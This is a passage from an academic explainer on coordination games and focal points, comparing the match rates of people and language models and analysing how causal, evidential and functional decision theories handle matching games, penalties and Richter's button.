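Schelling's observations were informal. When he asked people to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Two people chosen at random from this group would match about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if everyone had tossed a coin. However, he had no comparison group who named a side without trying to match anyone, so most people may have said heads out of habit, without thinking about their partners.

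### Picking, guessing and matching

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) compared a group who answered questions however they liked with a group who earned money for giving the same answers as an unknown partner. They measured success by the match rate, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer to a question. If *m* people out of *n* give a particular answer, the probability that both people drawn gave that answer is *m*/*n* × (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1), and the match rate is the sum of these probabilities over all the answers.

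People who were trying to match sometimes settled on different answers from those favoured by people who were simply picking, as Schelling had conjectured. But Bardsley and Ule (2012), in *Focal Points Revisited*, point out that relatively few questions produced this difference, and that mistaken beliefs about what stands out to other people could explain it when it occurred.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) adapted this design for 301 people in the United States and for language models. Each person answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. One group only had to give valid answers, one tried to match a partner, and one tried to differ from a partner. A randomly chosen question decided whether a participant won a $1 bonus. On average, two people from the first group gave the same answer 14 per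 cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for two people trying to match.

Open questions have no single chance rate to compare these figures with, but some of the 12 questions have a fixed number of answers. Two people choosing letters at random would match 4 per cent of the time. In the experiment, 42 per cent of pickers and 73 per cent of those trying to match chose A, so two people in the second group would both say A more than half the time. November rose from 11 per cent among pickers to 36 per cent among those trying to match, probably because the experiment took place on 24 November and participants could expect a partner to think of the current month. The number 1 was less popular than Schelling's account would suggest. Among those trying to match, 22 per cent chose it and 33 per cent chose 2.

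Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) asked a third group to guess what a picker had chosen, in order to compare two explanations of such results. One is team reasoning, in which players look for the rule that would serve the pair best. The other is cognitive hierarchy theory, in which players guess step by step what their partner will do. Players at the lowest level choose without any strategy, players at the next level make a best reply to them, and so on. If people match by step-by-step guessing, those trying to match should choose much as the third group does.

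One question offered Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. Pickers most often chose Jaguar, guessers most often chose Ferrari, and people trying to match most often chose Ford. Team reasoning predicts the last result if players divide the cars into one ordinary make and three luxury makes, which is the same problem as one blue block and three red ones.

Another question offered prizes of 10, 10, 10, 9, 9 and 8, which two players won by choosing the same item. Most pickers and guessers took a 10, but people trying to match most often chose the 8 because it was the only prize of its value. If players cannot tell the three 10s apart, two who both choose a 10 win 3.33 each on average. Two who choose a 9 average 4.5, and two who choose the 8 win 8.

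The researchers asked 14 questions in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham, with around 50 participants. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) summarize the results with a score that multiplies the match rate by the number of options, so that random choice scores 1. In Amsterdam, people scored 1.12 when picking, 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when trying to match. In Nottingham, they scored 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. Guessing produced much less agreement than matching in Amsterdam, but nearly as much in Nottingham. Bardsley and Ule report that only one of the two experiments gave strong evidence for team reasoning, so people may reason differently about different questions.

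### When the players prefer different matches

In all these games, partners win the same prize from a given match. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) also tested games in which each player did slightly better from a different match. Conspicuous labels helped people match when the payoffs were equal but lost much of their effect when the payoffs differed slightly.

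The size of the effect is surprising because a small difference in payoffs hardly changes anyone's best reply. Suppose that matching on X pays Ann 5 and Ben 5.10, and that matching on Y pays Ann 5.10 and Ben 5. Ann should choose X if her credence that Ben will choose it is above about 0.505, compared with 0.5 if the payoffs were equal. If X stands out at all, that should be enough for both of them to choose it.

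But the players may also consider the payoffs. If each chooses their own higher-paying option, Ann says Y and Ben says X. If each chooses the other's, the answers are swapped. In both cases they follow the same rule but fail to match. A player who suspects that her partner is thinking about the payoffs can't rely on the label, even if it is obvious to both of them.

### Different reasoning behind the same choice

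A higher match rate among people who are trying to match shows that they do more than say the first thing that comes to mind, but it doesn't show how they reason. A team reasoner chooses Ford because "the ordinary make" is the best rule for the pair. A causal decision theorist may choose Ford because she expects her partner to be equally likely to choose "the ordinary make" or "a luxury make", which gives her a one in two chance of matching with Ford and only one in six with any particular luxury make. An evidential decision theorist also chooses Ford if she expects her partner to adopt whichever description she adopts.

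Bardsley and Ule point out that the same behaviour can be explained by team reasoning or by best replies. In experiments by Crawford and colleagues and by Blume and Gneezy (2010), people had to match on one segment of a divided disc, and shading made one segment unique. People behaved in essentially the same way in both studies, but Crawford and colleagues interpreted this as team reasoning, and Blume and Gneezy as best replies to less sophisticated players. Bardsley and Ule consider both interpretations equally justified. The economist Gintis argued that best replies make team reasoning unnecessary as an explanation.

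The guessing group's choices in the 2010 experiments count against one version of the best-reply account. If the least sophisticated players behave like actual pickers, the best reply to them should be close to what the guessers chose, which was Ferrari. But a defender can say that the least sophisticated players choose at random between *descriptions*, in which case the best reply is Ford. We cannot tell from the choices which kind of player people imagine. Bardsley and Ule therefore ran an experiment on a game that Gintis had described, with losses for mismatching, in which team reasoning leads to a different number than a best reply to a random partner.

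To distinguish causal from evidential reasoning, an experimenter would have to vary how much evidence a player's choice gives her about her partner's choice, while keeping her overall expectation of what he will do constant. None of these experiments did this. An ordinary matching game cannot separate the two theories, because both recommend following a custom that the player expects others to follow.

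### Match rates among language models

Ballestero and colleagues put their 12 questions to 16 language models in November 2025. The models included Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o4-mini, as well as open models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Qwen. Each model answered every question 50 times under each of the three instructions, with no memory between runs. The prompt for matching told the model that another language model would answer at the same time, and that it would get a reward only if the answers were the same. The average match rates were:

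| Instruction | Two runs of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Give the same answer as a partner | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Give a different answer from a partner | 27% | 9% | 4% |

Models matched far more often than people did, even when the models had no reason to match. Two runs of the same model agreed 58 per cent of the time when the model was just naming an answer, about four fifths of the 72 per cent they reached when it was trying to match. The reward for matching may not explain all of the rise, because the matching prompt also told models to think thoroughly before answering, and the plain prompt did not.

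The models' choice of answers is better evidence that the reward made a difference. The number 1 made up 6 per cent of the models' answers when they could name any positive number and 79 per cent when they had to match. Schelling thought the rule "name the first" would lead people to that number, and in this experiment the models followed it much more often than the people did.

Individual models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched itself 85 per cent of the time with the incentive, up from 61 per cent without it. The smallest DeepSeek model reached only 39 per cent, not significantly better than people. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate fell with the incentive, from 89 per cent to 79 per cent. It was already giving the same answer nearly every time, and reasoning about which answer another model would choose may have moved some runs away from that answer.

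The third instruction turns the questions into anti-matching games, where similarity is a disadvantage. People still gave the same answer 4 per cent of the time, while two runs of the same model did so 27 per cent of the time. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, gave the same answer in 92 per cent of pairs when it was trying to match and in 93 per cent when it was trying to differ. Most models could list close to 100 valid answers to questions that had that many, so they did not lack alternatives. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to write such a list and then choose from it at random, two runs of the same model agreed only 12 per cent of the time.

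### Where models and people find different things obvious

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. Their main comparison uses seven open models: three versions of Llama from Meta, two of Qwen, and two sizes of GPT-oss from OpenAI. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. These are the average scores for people and for two of the model families, where 1 again represents random choice:

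| | Picking | Guessing | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam: people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam: Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam: Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham: people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham: Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham: Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People improved greatly when they tried to match, while the models started much higher and improved less. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of all seven models, people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. They state that people also outperformed each model family on these questions, both when guessing and when matching, but in their averages Llama scored higher than people in both cases.

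The differences are clearer on single questions. In one, participants chose between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, which means two of them would match 87 per cent of the time. The models often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, or 54 per cent. They scored slightly higher, 2.8, when they were asked to pick an option without trying to match.

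In another question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people chose Florida, whereas the models tended to choose whichever place was listed first. When the prompt recommended the option most different from the others, the models switched to Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and their score rose to 2.86, close to the 2.88 that people scored. But this score measures how well the models match each other. A model that chooses Ontario will not match a person who chooses Florida, even though each choice works well within its own group.

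Aharon and colleagues measured the mismatch between people and GPT-oss-120B by pooling their answers. Compared with people alone, the matching score fell by 0.54 in Amsterdam and by 0.87 in Nottingham. Telling the model to answer as someone from the same city reduced these drops to 0.09 and 0.49. The answers that Ballestero and colleagues collected show the same kind of mismatch. When asked to match on a car manufacturer, 47 per cent of people said Ford and 23 per cent said Toyota, while 98 per cent of the models' answers were Toyota. A person and a model drawn at random would match less than a quarter of the time, less often than two people would, even though two models would almost always match.

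Models and people coordinated better in a game where the clue was physical distance. In the Bargaining Table, two players each assign several discs on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree about a disc, its new owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Each player wants the discs, but the obvious compromise is to give each disc to the nearer player. Aharon and colleagues compared GPT-oss-120B's choices with students' choices from an earlier experiment. Pairs of students earned a combined 51.5 over all the games, while a student and the model together earned 60.8 or 61.3, depending on which side the model played. The model behaved much like a program that always gives a disc to the nearer player, so its partners lost less to disagreements.

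### High-stakes scenarios

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories, each built around a game with two options per player. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, wrote the stories, which describe risks from AI such as military escalation. In 180 of them, the two players only need to choose the same option. Two runs of the same model did so in 80 per cent of these stories on average, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro reached 92 per cent, while one Qwen model reached only 50 per cent. The models mostly chose the option that came first in the story.

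With explicit payoffs, the average success rate was 85 per cent, and shuffling the options reduced it by 10.5 percentage points. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost only 3 to 6 points, so they probably relied more on the content of the stories. Choosing the first option works very well when both players see the same list, but players in separate situations may not see the options in the same order.

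Another 141 stories are versions of the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to match but each prefers a different match. Two runs of the same model matched in only 47 per cent of them, slightly less often than if they had tossed coins. Crawford and colleagues found that such conflicting preferences undermined focal points. Similarity between the players can make matching even harder, because they mismatch whenever both choose their own favourite or both choose the other's. GPT-5 Nano matched in 23 per cent of these stories and Claude 4.5 Opus in 68 per cent.

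Results were also mixed in 317 Stag Hunts, where one option gives the highest payoff if both players choose it and the other is safer but has a lower payoff. Two runs of the same model both chose the better option in 57 per cent of cases. Across all the games, including prisoner's dilemmas, pairing different models lowered the rate of jointly best outcomes by 6 percentage points on average. Cobben and colleagues did not compare the models with people.

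### The reasons that models give

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. Ballestero and colleagues used another model to sort this reasoning by the kind of strategy it described. When models only had to name an answer, the reasoning usually mentioned no strategy or referred to whatever came to mind first. When models had to match, the reasoning was mostly about what the partner would find obvious or which answer was uniquely suited to the task. When models had to differ, the reasoning mostly recommended obscure answers.

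These are sensible strategies, but the texts changed more than the answers did. The share of texts with appropriate strategic reasoning rose by 68 percentage points between picking and matching, while the match rate rose by 14 points. This is partly because many runs already agreed before they had a reason to. A model may also describe the right strategy and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

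Some of the models' reasoning on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions was less convincing. Aharon and colleagues report that models often chose the first option because they expected another model to do the same, although the options were in random order. Many chose 1979 from a list of years because it was the only prime number, whereas people preferred 2000. When told to think like someone from Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B often settled on 1978, the year the local football club won the league. There are many such facts about Nottingham, and a partner who thinks for as long might find a different one.

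Giving GPT-oss more time to reason did not improve its scores and sometimes lowered them. After reasoning at length, it often chose the first option on the list. In a matching game, more reasoning helps only if it leads both players to the same option, and it may turn up more reasons for choosing each one.

None of these texts shows which decision theory a model follows. "My partner will probably say Paris, so I should too" is best-reply reasoning, which fits CDT. "My partner reasons as I do, so we will both say Paris" sounds like EDT or FDT, but a causal decision theorist can also use her own inclinations as evidence about her partner before she chooses.

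### Are two runs of a model duplicates?

A language model seems to offer a real example of the duplicate philosophers have imagined. Two runs can have identical prompts and identical weights, the numbers fixed by training. If the model always gave its most probable answer, the runs would also give identical answers. Ballestero and colleagues point out that such runs would always win a matching game and always lose an anti-matching game, as exact duplicates do.

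In ordinary use, however, a model draws its words at random from probabilities it calculates, so two runs are like two rolls of the same weighted die. If a model gives one answer 85 per cent of the time and scatters the rest widely, two runs match about 72 per cent of the time, which is also the average that Ballestero and colleagues found. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At the lowest temperature, the match rates of the ten models they tested rose under all three instructions. At the highest, the rates fell, but not significantly in statistical terms.

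This randomness matters for EDT because it affects how much one run's choice reveals about the other's. Suppose two runs play Hi-Lo, and each is known to play High with probability exactly 0.2. The draws are independent, so playing High gives a run no new evidence about its partner. High is worth 0.4 and Low is worth 0.8, so both EDT and CDT recommend Low. Now suppose instead that the model always plays the same way, with a 20 per cent chance that it always plays High. The overall probability of High is the same, so CDT still recommends Low. But playing High now shows that the partner plays High too, so EDT values High at 2 and Low at 1, and recommends High. Two runs with identical weights therefore count as duplicates for EDT only if one run's answer is informative about the other's, given what the agent already knows about the model.

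FDT treats the rule that assigns the probabilities as the shared procedure. It recommends a rule that always returns High, because both runs would then play High and get 2, even though each run makes its own draw. In the plain matching game, this reasoning doesn't determine which answer the rule should favour, and a rule that gives heads and tails equal probabilities produces a match only half the time. Duplicates who draw at random can therefore use the same probabilities and still fail to "break ties in the same way".

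Prompts in real use also differ, which can make two runs' choices diverge more than the random draws do. Ballestero and colleagues gave 14 models short descriptions of the people they were playing for, with different ages, occupations and levels of education. The models' match rates moved towards those of people, but the models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing. The order of options can have a similar effect, as the shuffled stories showed. Two runs with the same weights may both follow the rule "take the first option" and still choose different options because their lists are ordered differently.

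Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy made little difference to the match rate, which rose by 1.7 points when the models were trying to match and fell by 2 points when they were trying to differ. Neither change was statistically significant. In their written reasoning, the models referred to copies more often and, in the anti-matching games, discussed randomizing more. Only the models that do not write out long reasoning became clearly better at differing from a copy. In the matching games, the information may have been of little use, because a model that already expects its partner to find Paris obvious gains no new reason to choose Paris when it learns that the partner is a copy.

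### The theories that models endorse

Researchers have also asked language models directly which decision theory they favour. Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) published a set of questions for doing this. Some have correct answers and test whether a model can work out what a theory recommends. Another 130 test the model's attitudes, and each answer is scored as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Separating the two kinds of question is useful because a model can describe CDT accurately without accepting it.

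A 2026 experiment used the attitude questions to test whether training can change a model's views. The researchers trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The model produced 16 answers to each prompt. The training method scored each answer by how it would do against the others and made answers with above-average scores more likely.

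This method favours defection even though mutual cooperation has a higher payoff. If 90 per cent of the answers cooperate, a cooperator gets about 0.8 on average and a defector about 1.8, while the average over all the answers is 0.9. Training therefore makes defection more likely, until all the copies defect and get nothing. It rewards an answer for doing well against the others as they are, which is how CDT evaluates an act, and not for what would happen if all the copies changed together.

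The researchers then asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory it thought correct. It was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as it had been before training. They also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not had this training, 100 times each, and both chose FDT every time. On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Most of the questions that switched to CDT were not prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so the effect had spread beyond the cases Kimi trained on. The researchers caution that they designed the training to produce the effect cheaply and cannot estimate how strong it would be in the training of commercial models.

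A model could prefer FDT when asked about philosophy and still defect in a game that it doesn't connect with the question. Behaviour also depends on the game's framing. Cobben and colleagues found that two runs of a model both cooperated in 47 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas when they had the full story, but that models defected about 91 per cent of the time when they saw only the payoffs. The prompts did not describe the models' partners as copies, so these results don't show whether the models would act on a belief in FDT. They do make it risky to predict how a model will play from its general statements of principle.

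Kimi was trained on prisoner's dilemmas, and the later questions asked for opinions or for verdicts on hypothetical cases, so these tests were not matching games either. Three of the questions on which Kimi switched to CDT involved a stag hunt, but Kimi was not playing it for points. In a matching game, a change of decision theory might not change the model's answers, because a model that follows CDT will also say "Paris" if it expects its partner to say it.

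The same training method would have different effects in Hi-Lo. Suppose that a share *x* of the answers to a prompt play High. Against the others, High earns about 2*x* and Low about 1 − *x*, so training makes High more likely if *x* is above one third and less likely if it is below. CDT uses the same threshold. A model that started with High in less than a third of its answers would learn to play Low. In the plain matching game, training would strengthen whichever answer was already more common. Heads would earn the same score whether the model chose it as a best reply or by thinking about copies, so training on that game would not favor one theory over another.

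## What penalties for failing to match change

In most of the games so far, players who failed to match got nothing. Failing to match can be much worse, as it is for the drivers on the narrow road. Under CDT, the effect of such a penalty depends on who suffers it. In the plain matching game, a penalty that both players suffer has no effect on what they choose, however large it is.

### A loss for both players

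Suppose that each player loses *k* if they fail to match. In the plain matching game, where *p* is the agent's credence that her partner says heads, CDT's values become:

Heads: *p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Tails: (1 − *p*) − *kp*

Heads is better by (1 + *k*)(2*p* − 1), which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. The threshold stays at one half for every *k* because the penalty for a mismatch is the same whether the agent says heads or tails. The penalty changes only the size of the advantage. With *p* at 0.6, heads is better by 0.2 if there is no penalty and by 20 if the penalty is 99. The agent says heads in both cases, although finding out beforehand what her partner will say is worth more to her when the penalty is larger. If *p* is one half, she remains indifferent, and two players who toss coins now average (1 − *k*)/2 each.

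In Hi-Lo, where *p* is her credence that her partner plays High, the values are:

High: 2*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Low: (1 − *p*) − *kp*

High is better when *p* exceeds (1 + *k*)/(3 + 2*k*). This threshold is one third when *k* is zero, two fifths when *k* is 1, and close to one half when *k* is very large. As the penalty grows, avoiding a mismatch matters more and the difference between the prizes matters less, so Hi-Lo becomes more like the plain matching game. The penalty can change an agent's choice only if her credence lies between one third and one half, and it moves her towards Low, the worse match. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.45 plays High until *k* reaches 3.5 and Low after that.

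### Charging only one player

The threshold moves much further if only the player who chose High is penalized for a mismatch. High is still worth 2*p* − *k*(1 − *p*), but Low is now worth 1 − *p*, so High is better when *p* exceeds (1 + *k*)/(3 + *k*). If only the player who chose Low is penalized, the threshold is 1/(3 + *k*), so a larger penalty makes High better at lower values of *p*.

All these thresholds follow from a general formula for symmetric games with two options in *The Value of a Coordination Game* (Kets, Kager and Sandroni 2022). The threshold is what a player loses by choosing High when her partner chooses Low, divided by the sum of that loss and what she loses by choosing Low when her partner chooses High.

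| Penalty *k* | Both players pay | Only the High player pays | Only the Low player pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

When a mismatch penalizes only the High player, Low becomes risk-dominant once the penalty *k* exceeds 1, because it is then the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to play either option. High-High is still payoff-dominant, so the two criteria conflict. Harsanyi put payoff dominance first in his work with Selten but later preferred risk dominance.

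Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, note that evolutionary models also support risk dominance. In these models, members of a large population usually make the best reply to what the others are doing but occasionally make a mistake. Suppose *k* is 3, so that the threshold is two thirds. If everyone plays High, Low becomes the best reply once just over a third of the population has played it by mistake. If everyone plays Low, High becomes the best reply only once just over two thirds have played it by mistake. The first shift is much more likely, so the population spends most of its time at Low. This long-run result has little bearing on a single choice, however. An agent who is 90 per cent confident that her partner will play High should still play it.

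Reducing a penalty can make everyone worse off, because a penalty can keep everyone choosing the same option. Suppose that the High player's penalty is 10 and everyone plays Low, which gives each player 1. If the penalty falls to 0.5 and half the population switches to High, the average payoff falls to 2/4 + 1/4 − 0.5/4 + 0/4 = 0.625. The average falls because players now mismatch half the time, even though no payoff in the table has gone down.

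Kets and colleagues prove a similar result for subsidies. In their model, each player has an impulse towards one option, works out the best reply to the impulses she expects her partner to have, then the best reply to that, and so on. A subsidy for investing makes players more likely to invest, whatever their impulses. But if nobody invested before and only some do now, the losses from mismatches can exceed the benefit, particularly when investing alone has a low payoff and the subsidy is modest.

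### A fine on one option

Unlike a penalty for failing to match, a fine for saying tails applies even when both players say tails. If the fine is *f*, heads in the plain matching game is worth *p* and tails is worth 1 − *p* − *f*, so heads is better when *p* exceeds (1 − *f*)/2. A fine of 0.2 lowers this threshold to 0.4. It also makes matching on heads worth more than matching on tails, so the players now face a version of Hi-Lo.

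With a fine above 1, heads is dominant. Even if the agent is certain her partner will say tails, matching him gets her 1 − *f*, which is less than the 0 she gets from a mismatch. Each player can therefore predict the other's choice from common knowledge of rationality, without the endless series of beliefs about beliefs that made CDT indeterminate. Both say heads, so neither pays the fine. A penalty for failing to match can't make heads dominant, however large it is, because tails remains the best reply to tails.

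### Partners who tend to choose alike

An evidential or functional decision theorist who plays with her duplicate assigns probability zero to a mismatch whichever option she takes, so she still plays High whatever the size of *k*.

A causal decision theorist is just as certain that she and her duplicate will match, but the penalty can still change what she does. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.36 that they will both play High. With no penalty, High is worth 0.72 and Low 0.64. If each would lose 1 from a mismatch, High is worth 0.08 and Low 0.28. If she then deliberates as in the earlier model, she becomes certain of High in the first case and of Low in the second. The penalty therefore leaves her and her duplicate each 1 worse off, even though she knows they will never incur it.

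A less reliable partner matches either of her choices with probability *q*. If both players incur the penalty for a mismatch, EDT values High at 2*q* − *k*(1 − *q*) and Low at *q* − *k*(1 − *q*). The penalty term is the same for both choices, so High is better by *q*. If only the High player incurs the penalty, Low is worth *q*, and EDT recommends High when *q* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 9, for instance, it recommends High if her partner matches her 95 per cent of the time, but Low if her partner matches her 85 per cent of the time, even though matching on Low is worth less.

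FDT gives a similar answer if the agent is unsure whether her partner runs her procedure. Let *c* be the probability that he does, and suppose that he otherwise always plays Low. Playing Low guarantees her a match and a payoff of 1. Playing High has an expected payoff of 2*c* − *k*(1 − *c*), so it is better only if *c* exceeds (1 + *k*)/(2 + *k*). This threshold rises from one half with no penalty to two thirds with a penalty of 1 and 10/11 with a penalty of 9.

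A penalty can also make causal theorists' rules for choosing between self-ratifying options disagree. With a duplicate, Arntzenius's rule still selects High whatever the penalty. But when only the High player is penalized, the payoffs added under Gallow's rule total 2 − *k* for High and 1 for Low, so it selects Low when *k* is above 1.

### The option to stay out

People who fear the penalty for a mismatch can often refuse to play. To model this, the plain matching game needs a third option, staying out. If either player stays out, both get 0. If both play, each gets 1 for a match and loses *k* for a mismatch.

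Suppose a causal decision theorist plays this game with her duplicate and thinks the duplicate equally likely to say heads or tails. If *e* is her credence that the duplicate enters, saying heads and saying tails are each worth *e*(1 − *k*)/2. When *k* is above 1, this is less than 0 unless she is certain the duplicate will stay out, so she stays out. Her duplicate reasons the same way, and both players get nothing. Under EDT and FDT, saying heads and saying tails are each worth 1, so two duplicates who follow either theory enter, break the tie the same way and win.

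A causal decision theorist might blame the agent's credences for this failure. If the agent knows that she always says the alphabetically first option when two are tied, she should expect her duplicate to say heads on entering. Saying heads is then worth *e*, and she enters. More generally, she enters if she is more than *k*/(1 + *k*) confident that the duplicate, having entered, will say one particular side. This defence is reasonable if the agent knows her own habits. If she doesn't, she is still certain that she and her duplicate would match, but under CDT that certainty doesn't count in favour of entering.

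With an ordinary stranger, staying out may be sensible under all three theories. If the choices are independent and heads and tails are equally likely, entering has a negative expected value whenever *k* is above 1. A focal point can make entering worthwhile. In Schelling's informal sample, six in seven people said heads, so someone matched at random with one of them should enter and say heads if *k* is below 6. However, those people might have chosen differently if they could have stayed out.

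### A bet that CDT accepts at an expected loss

CDT kept the agent out of a game she would have won. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a bet that CDT leads an agent to take even though it loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to take. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

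Whichever box he takes, there is only a 25 per cent chance that it contains the money. Buying a box therefore has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and EDT recommends buying neither. Under CDT, however, the buyer uses the credences he had before taking his own choice into account. He knows that at least one box contains $3, so his credences for the two boxes add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box seems to have an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it, but once he has paid, he expects to have lost money.

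The buyer wants his choice to differ from the prediction, while the seller wants them to match, so their interests conflict, unlike those of players in a matching game. But the mistake, if it is one, arises in both cases because CDT's formula leaves out what the agent's act indicates about the other party. That information would have favored entering the game with a duplicate, but here it counts against buying. The bet is more damaging to CDT because the seller profits from it and so has a reason to offer it, whereas nobody gains by keeping duplicates out of a matching game.

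Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A causal decision theorist expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers, but he cannot commit on Monday to refusing on Tuesday.

Defenders of CDT might deny that anyone could predict them so well. But the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can make a profit by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer could protect himself by tossing a coin that she cannot predict, which would give him an even chance of finding the money. But CDT never requires this, because choosing one of the boxes is always at least as good as tossing the coin. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and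 empty both boxes if she saw one.

One could instead modify CDT by requiring choices to be self-ratifying, but this doesn't help with the bet, because none of the three options passes the test. An agent who expected to buy one box would prefer the other, and an agent who expected to buy neither would prefer to buy one. Saying heads does pass in the matching game with a duplicate, because if both players are going to say heads, a player would lose by saying tails and get nothing by staying out.

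Another modification gives the agent several probability distributions and has her judge each option by whichever makes it look worst. The buyer might have one distribution on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is. Both purchases then look bad, so he declines. But the same rule would worsen the problem in the matching game for an agent who plays with her duplicate. If one of her distributions makes heads very likely and another makes tails very likely, both ways of entering look bad, and she stays out even when the penalty is far below 1.

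A third possibility is for the buyer to follow on Tuesday the plan CDT would have chosen on Monday. This saves him the $0.20, because buying nothing is better than paying to cancel. If there is only one decision, this makes no difference and he still buys a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the bet "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. Their argument is convincing against the plain formula when others can predict the agent, but it leaves open whether a causal theory with different credences or a further rule could avoid the loss.

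### Richter's button

Reed Richter devised a game in the 1980s in which the worst outcome is a very large loss. Schwarz, in *Ah, sh, push it!* (2008), gives the payoffs in euros. Two people sit in separate rooms, each with a button:

| | Partner pushes | Partner doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| Don't push | 100, 100 | −1,000, −1,000 |

In this anti-matching game, the players do best if exactly one of them pushes. They take the large loss when they match on the wrong option, not when they fail to match.

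Let *p* be the agent's credence that her partner pushes. Under CDT, pushing has an expected value of 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*), and not pushing has an expected value of 100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*). Not pushing is better only if *p* exceeds 1,100/1,190, or about 0.924. If the players got 0 instead of losing 1,000 when neither pushed, the threshold would be 100/190, or about 0.526. The loss therefore makes a causal decision theorist much more willing to push, and she will almost certainly push with a stranger she knows little about.

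With a duplicate, pushing brings 10 and not pushing loses 1,000, so EDT and FDT both recommend pushing. Under CDT, the agent cannot settle on either option. If she becomes certain that she will push, she is certain that her duplicate will too, so not pushing would bring her 100 instead of 10. If she becomes certain that she won't push, pushing would bring her 100 instead of a loss of 1,000. Changing the size of the loss changes the credence at which CDT's advice switches, but doesn't make either choice stable.

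The deliberation model led to certainty in Hi-Lo, but it does not here. An agent becomes less confident that she will push if her credence is above 0.924, and more confident if it is below. Small adjustments therefore bring her towards 0.924, where each option seems to be worth about 16.8. That would be her average payoff if she and her partner each chose at random, independently, with this probability of pushing. But deterministic duplicates always choose alike, so they can't get 100, and a credence of 0.924 in pushing leaves her a 7.6 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Her expected payoff is therefore about −66.

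Schwarz's earlier *A puzzle for causal decision theory* describes a game with no large loss. Both players get 0 if they both choose the first option, 1 if they both choose the second, and 2 if they choose differently. Under CDT, the first option is better when the agent is more than two thirds confident that her partner will choose the second. Duplicates face the same instability as with the button, and Schwarz still thinks they should choose the second option. He finds this more compelling than the case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem against a perfect predictor. He has difficulty reaching this verdict with CDT because, if a small change in one duplicate's brain had made her choose differently, nothing would have changed in the other's brain.

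One way to defend CDT is to say that an agent who doesn't push has strange beliefs, since CDT permits not pushing only if she is at least 92.4 per cent confident that her partner will push. Schwarz finds that confidence especially odd in someone who is considering not pushing and knows that her duplicate will do the same. He therefore rejects the view that all options are equally rational in an unstable problem. Gallow and Barnett's proposal to compare how ratifiable the options are would support him, because pushing is worse than not pushing by 90 when the agent is certain that she will push, whereas not pushing is worse than pushing by 1,100 when she is certain that she won't.

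*Push the Button* (Ahmed 2012) defends CDT more directly in cases where it recommends an option that probably causes the best outcome but is also evidence that it causes the worst. An agent who is nearly certain that her duplicate will push is in this position when she considers not pushing. Ahmed argues that if the usual intuition against CDT were right in his case, preferences would have to violate transitivity in another case. An agent could then prefer one option to a second and the second to a third without preferring the first to the third. He considers this untenable, so he keeps CDT. His argument will not persuade someone who is surer of the intuition than of transitivity.

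### An ideally rational partner

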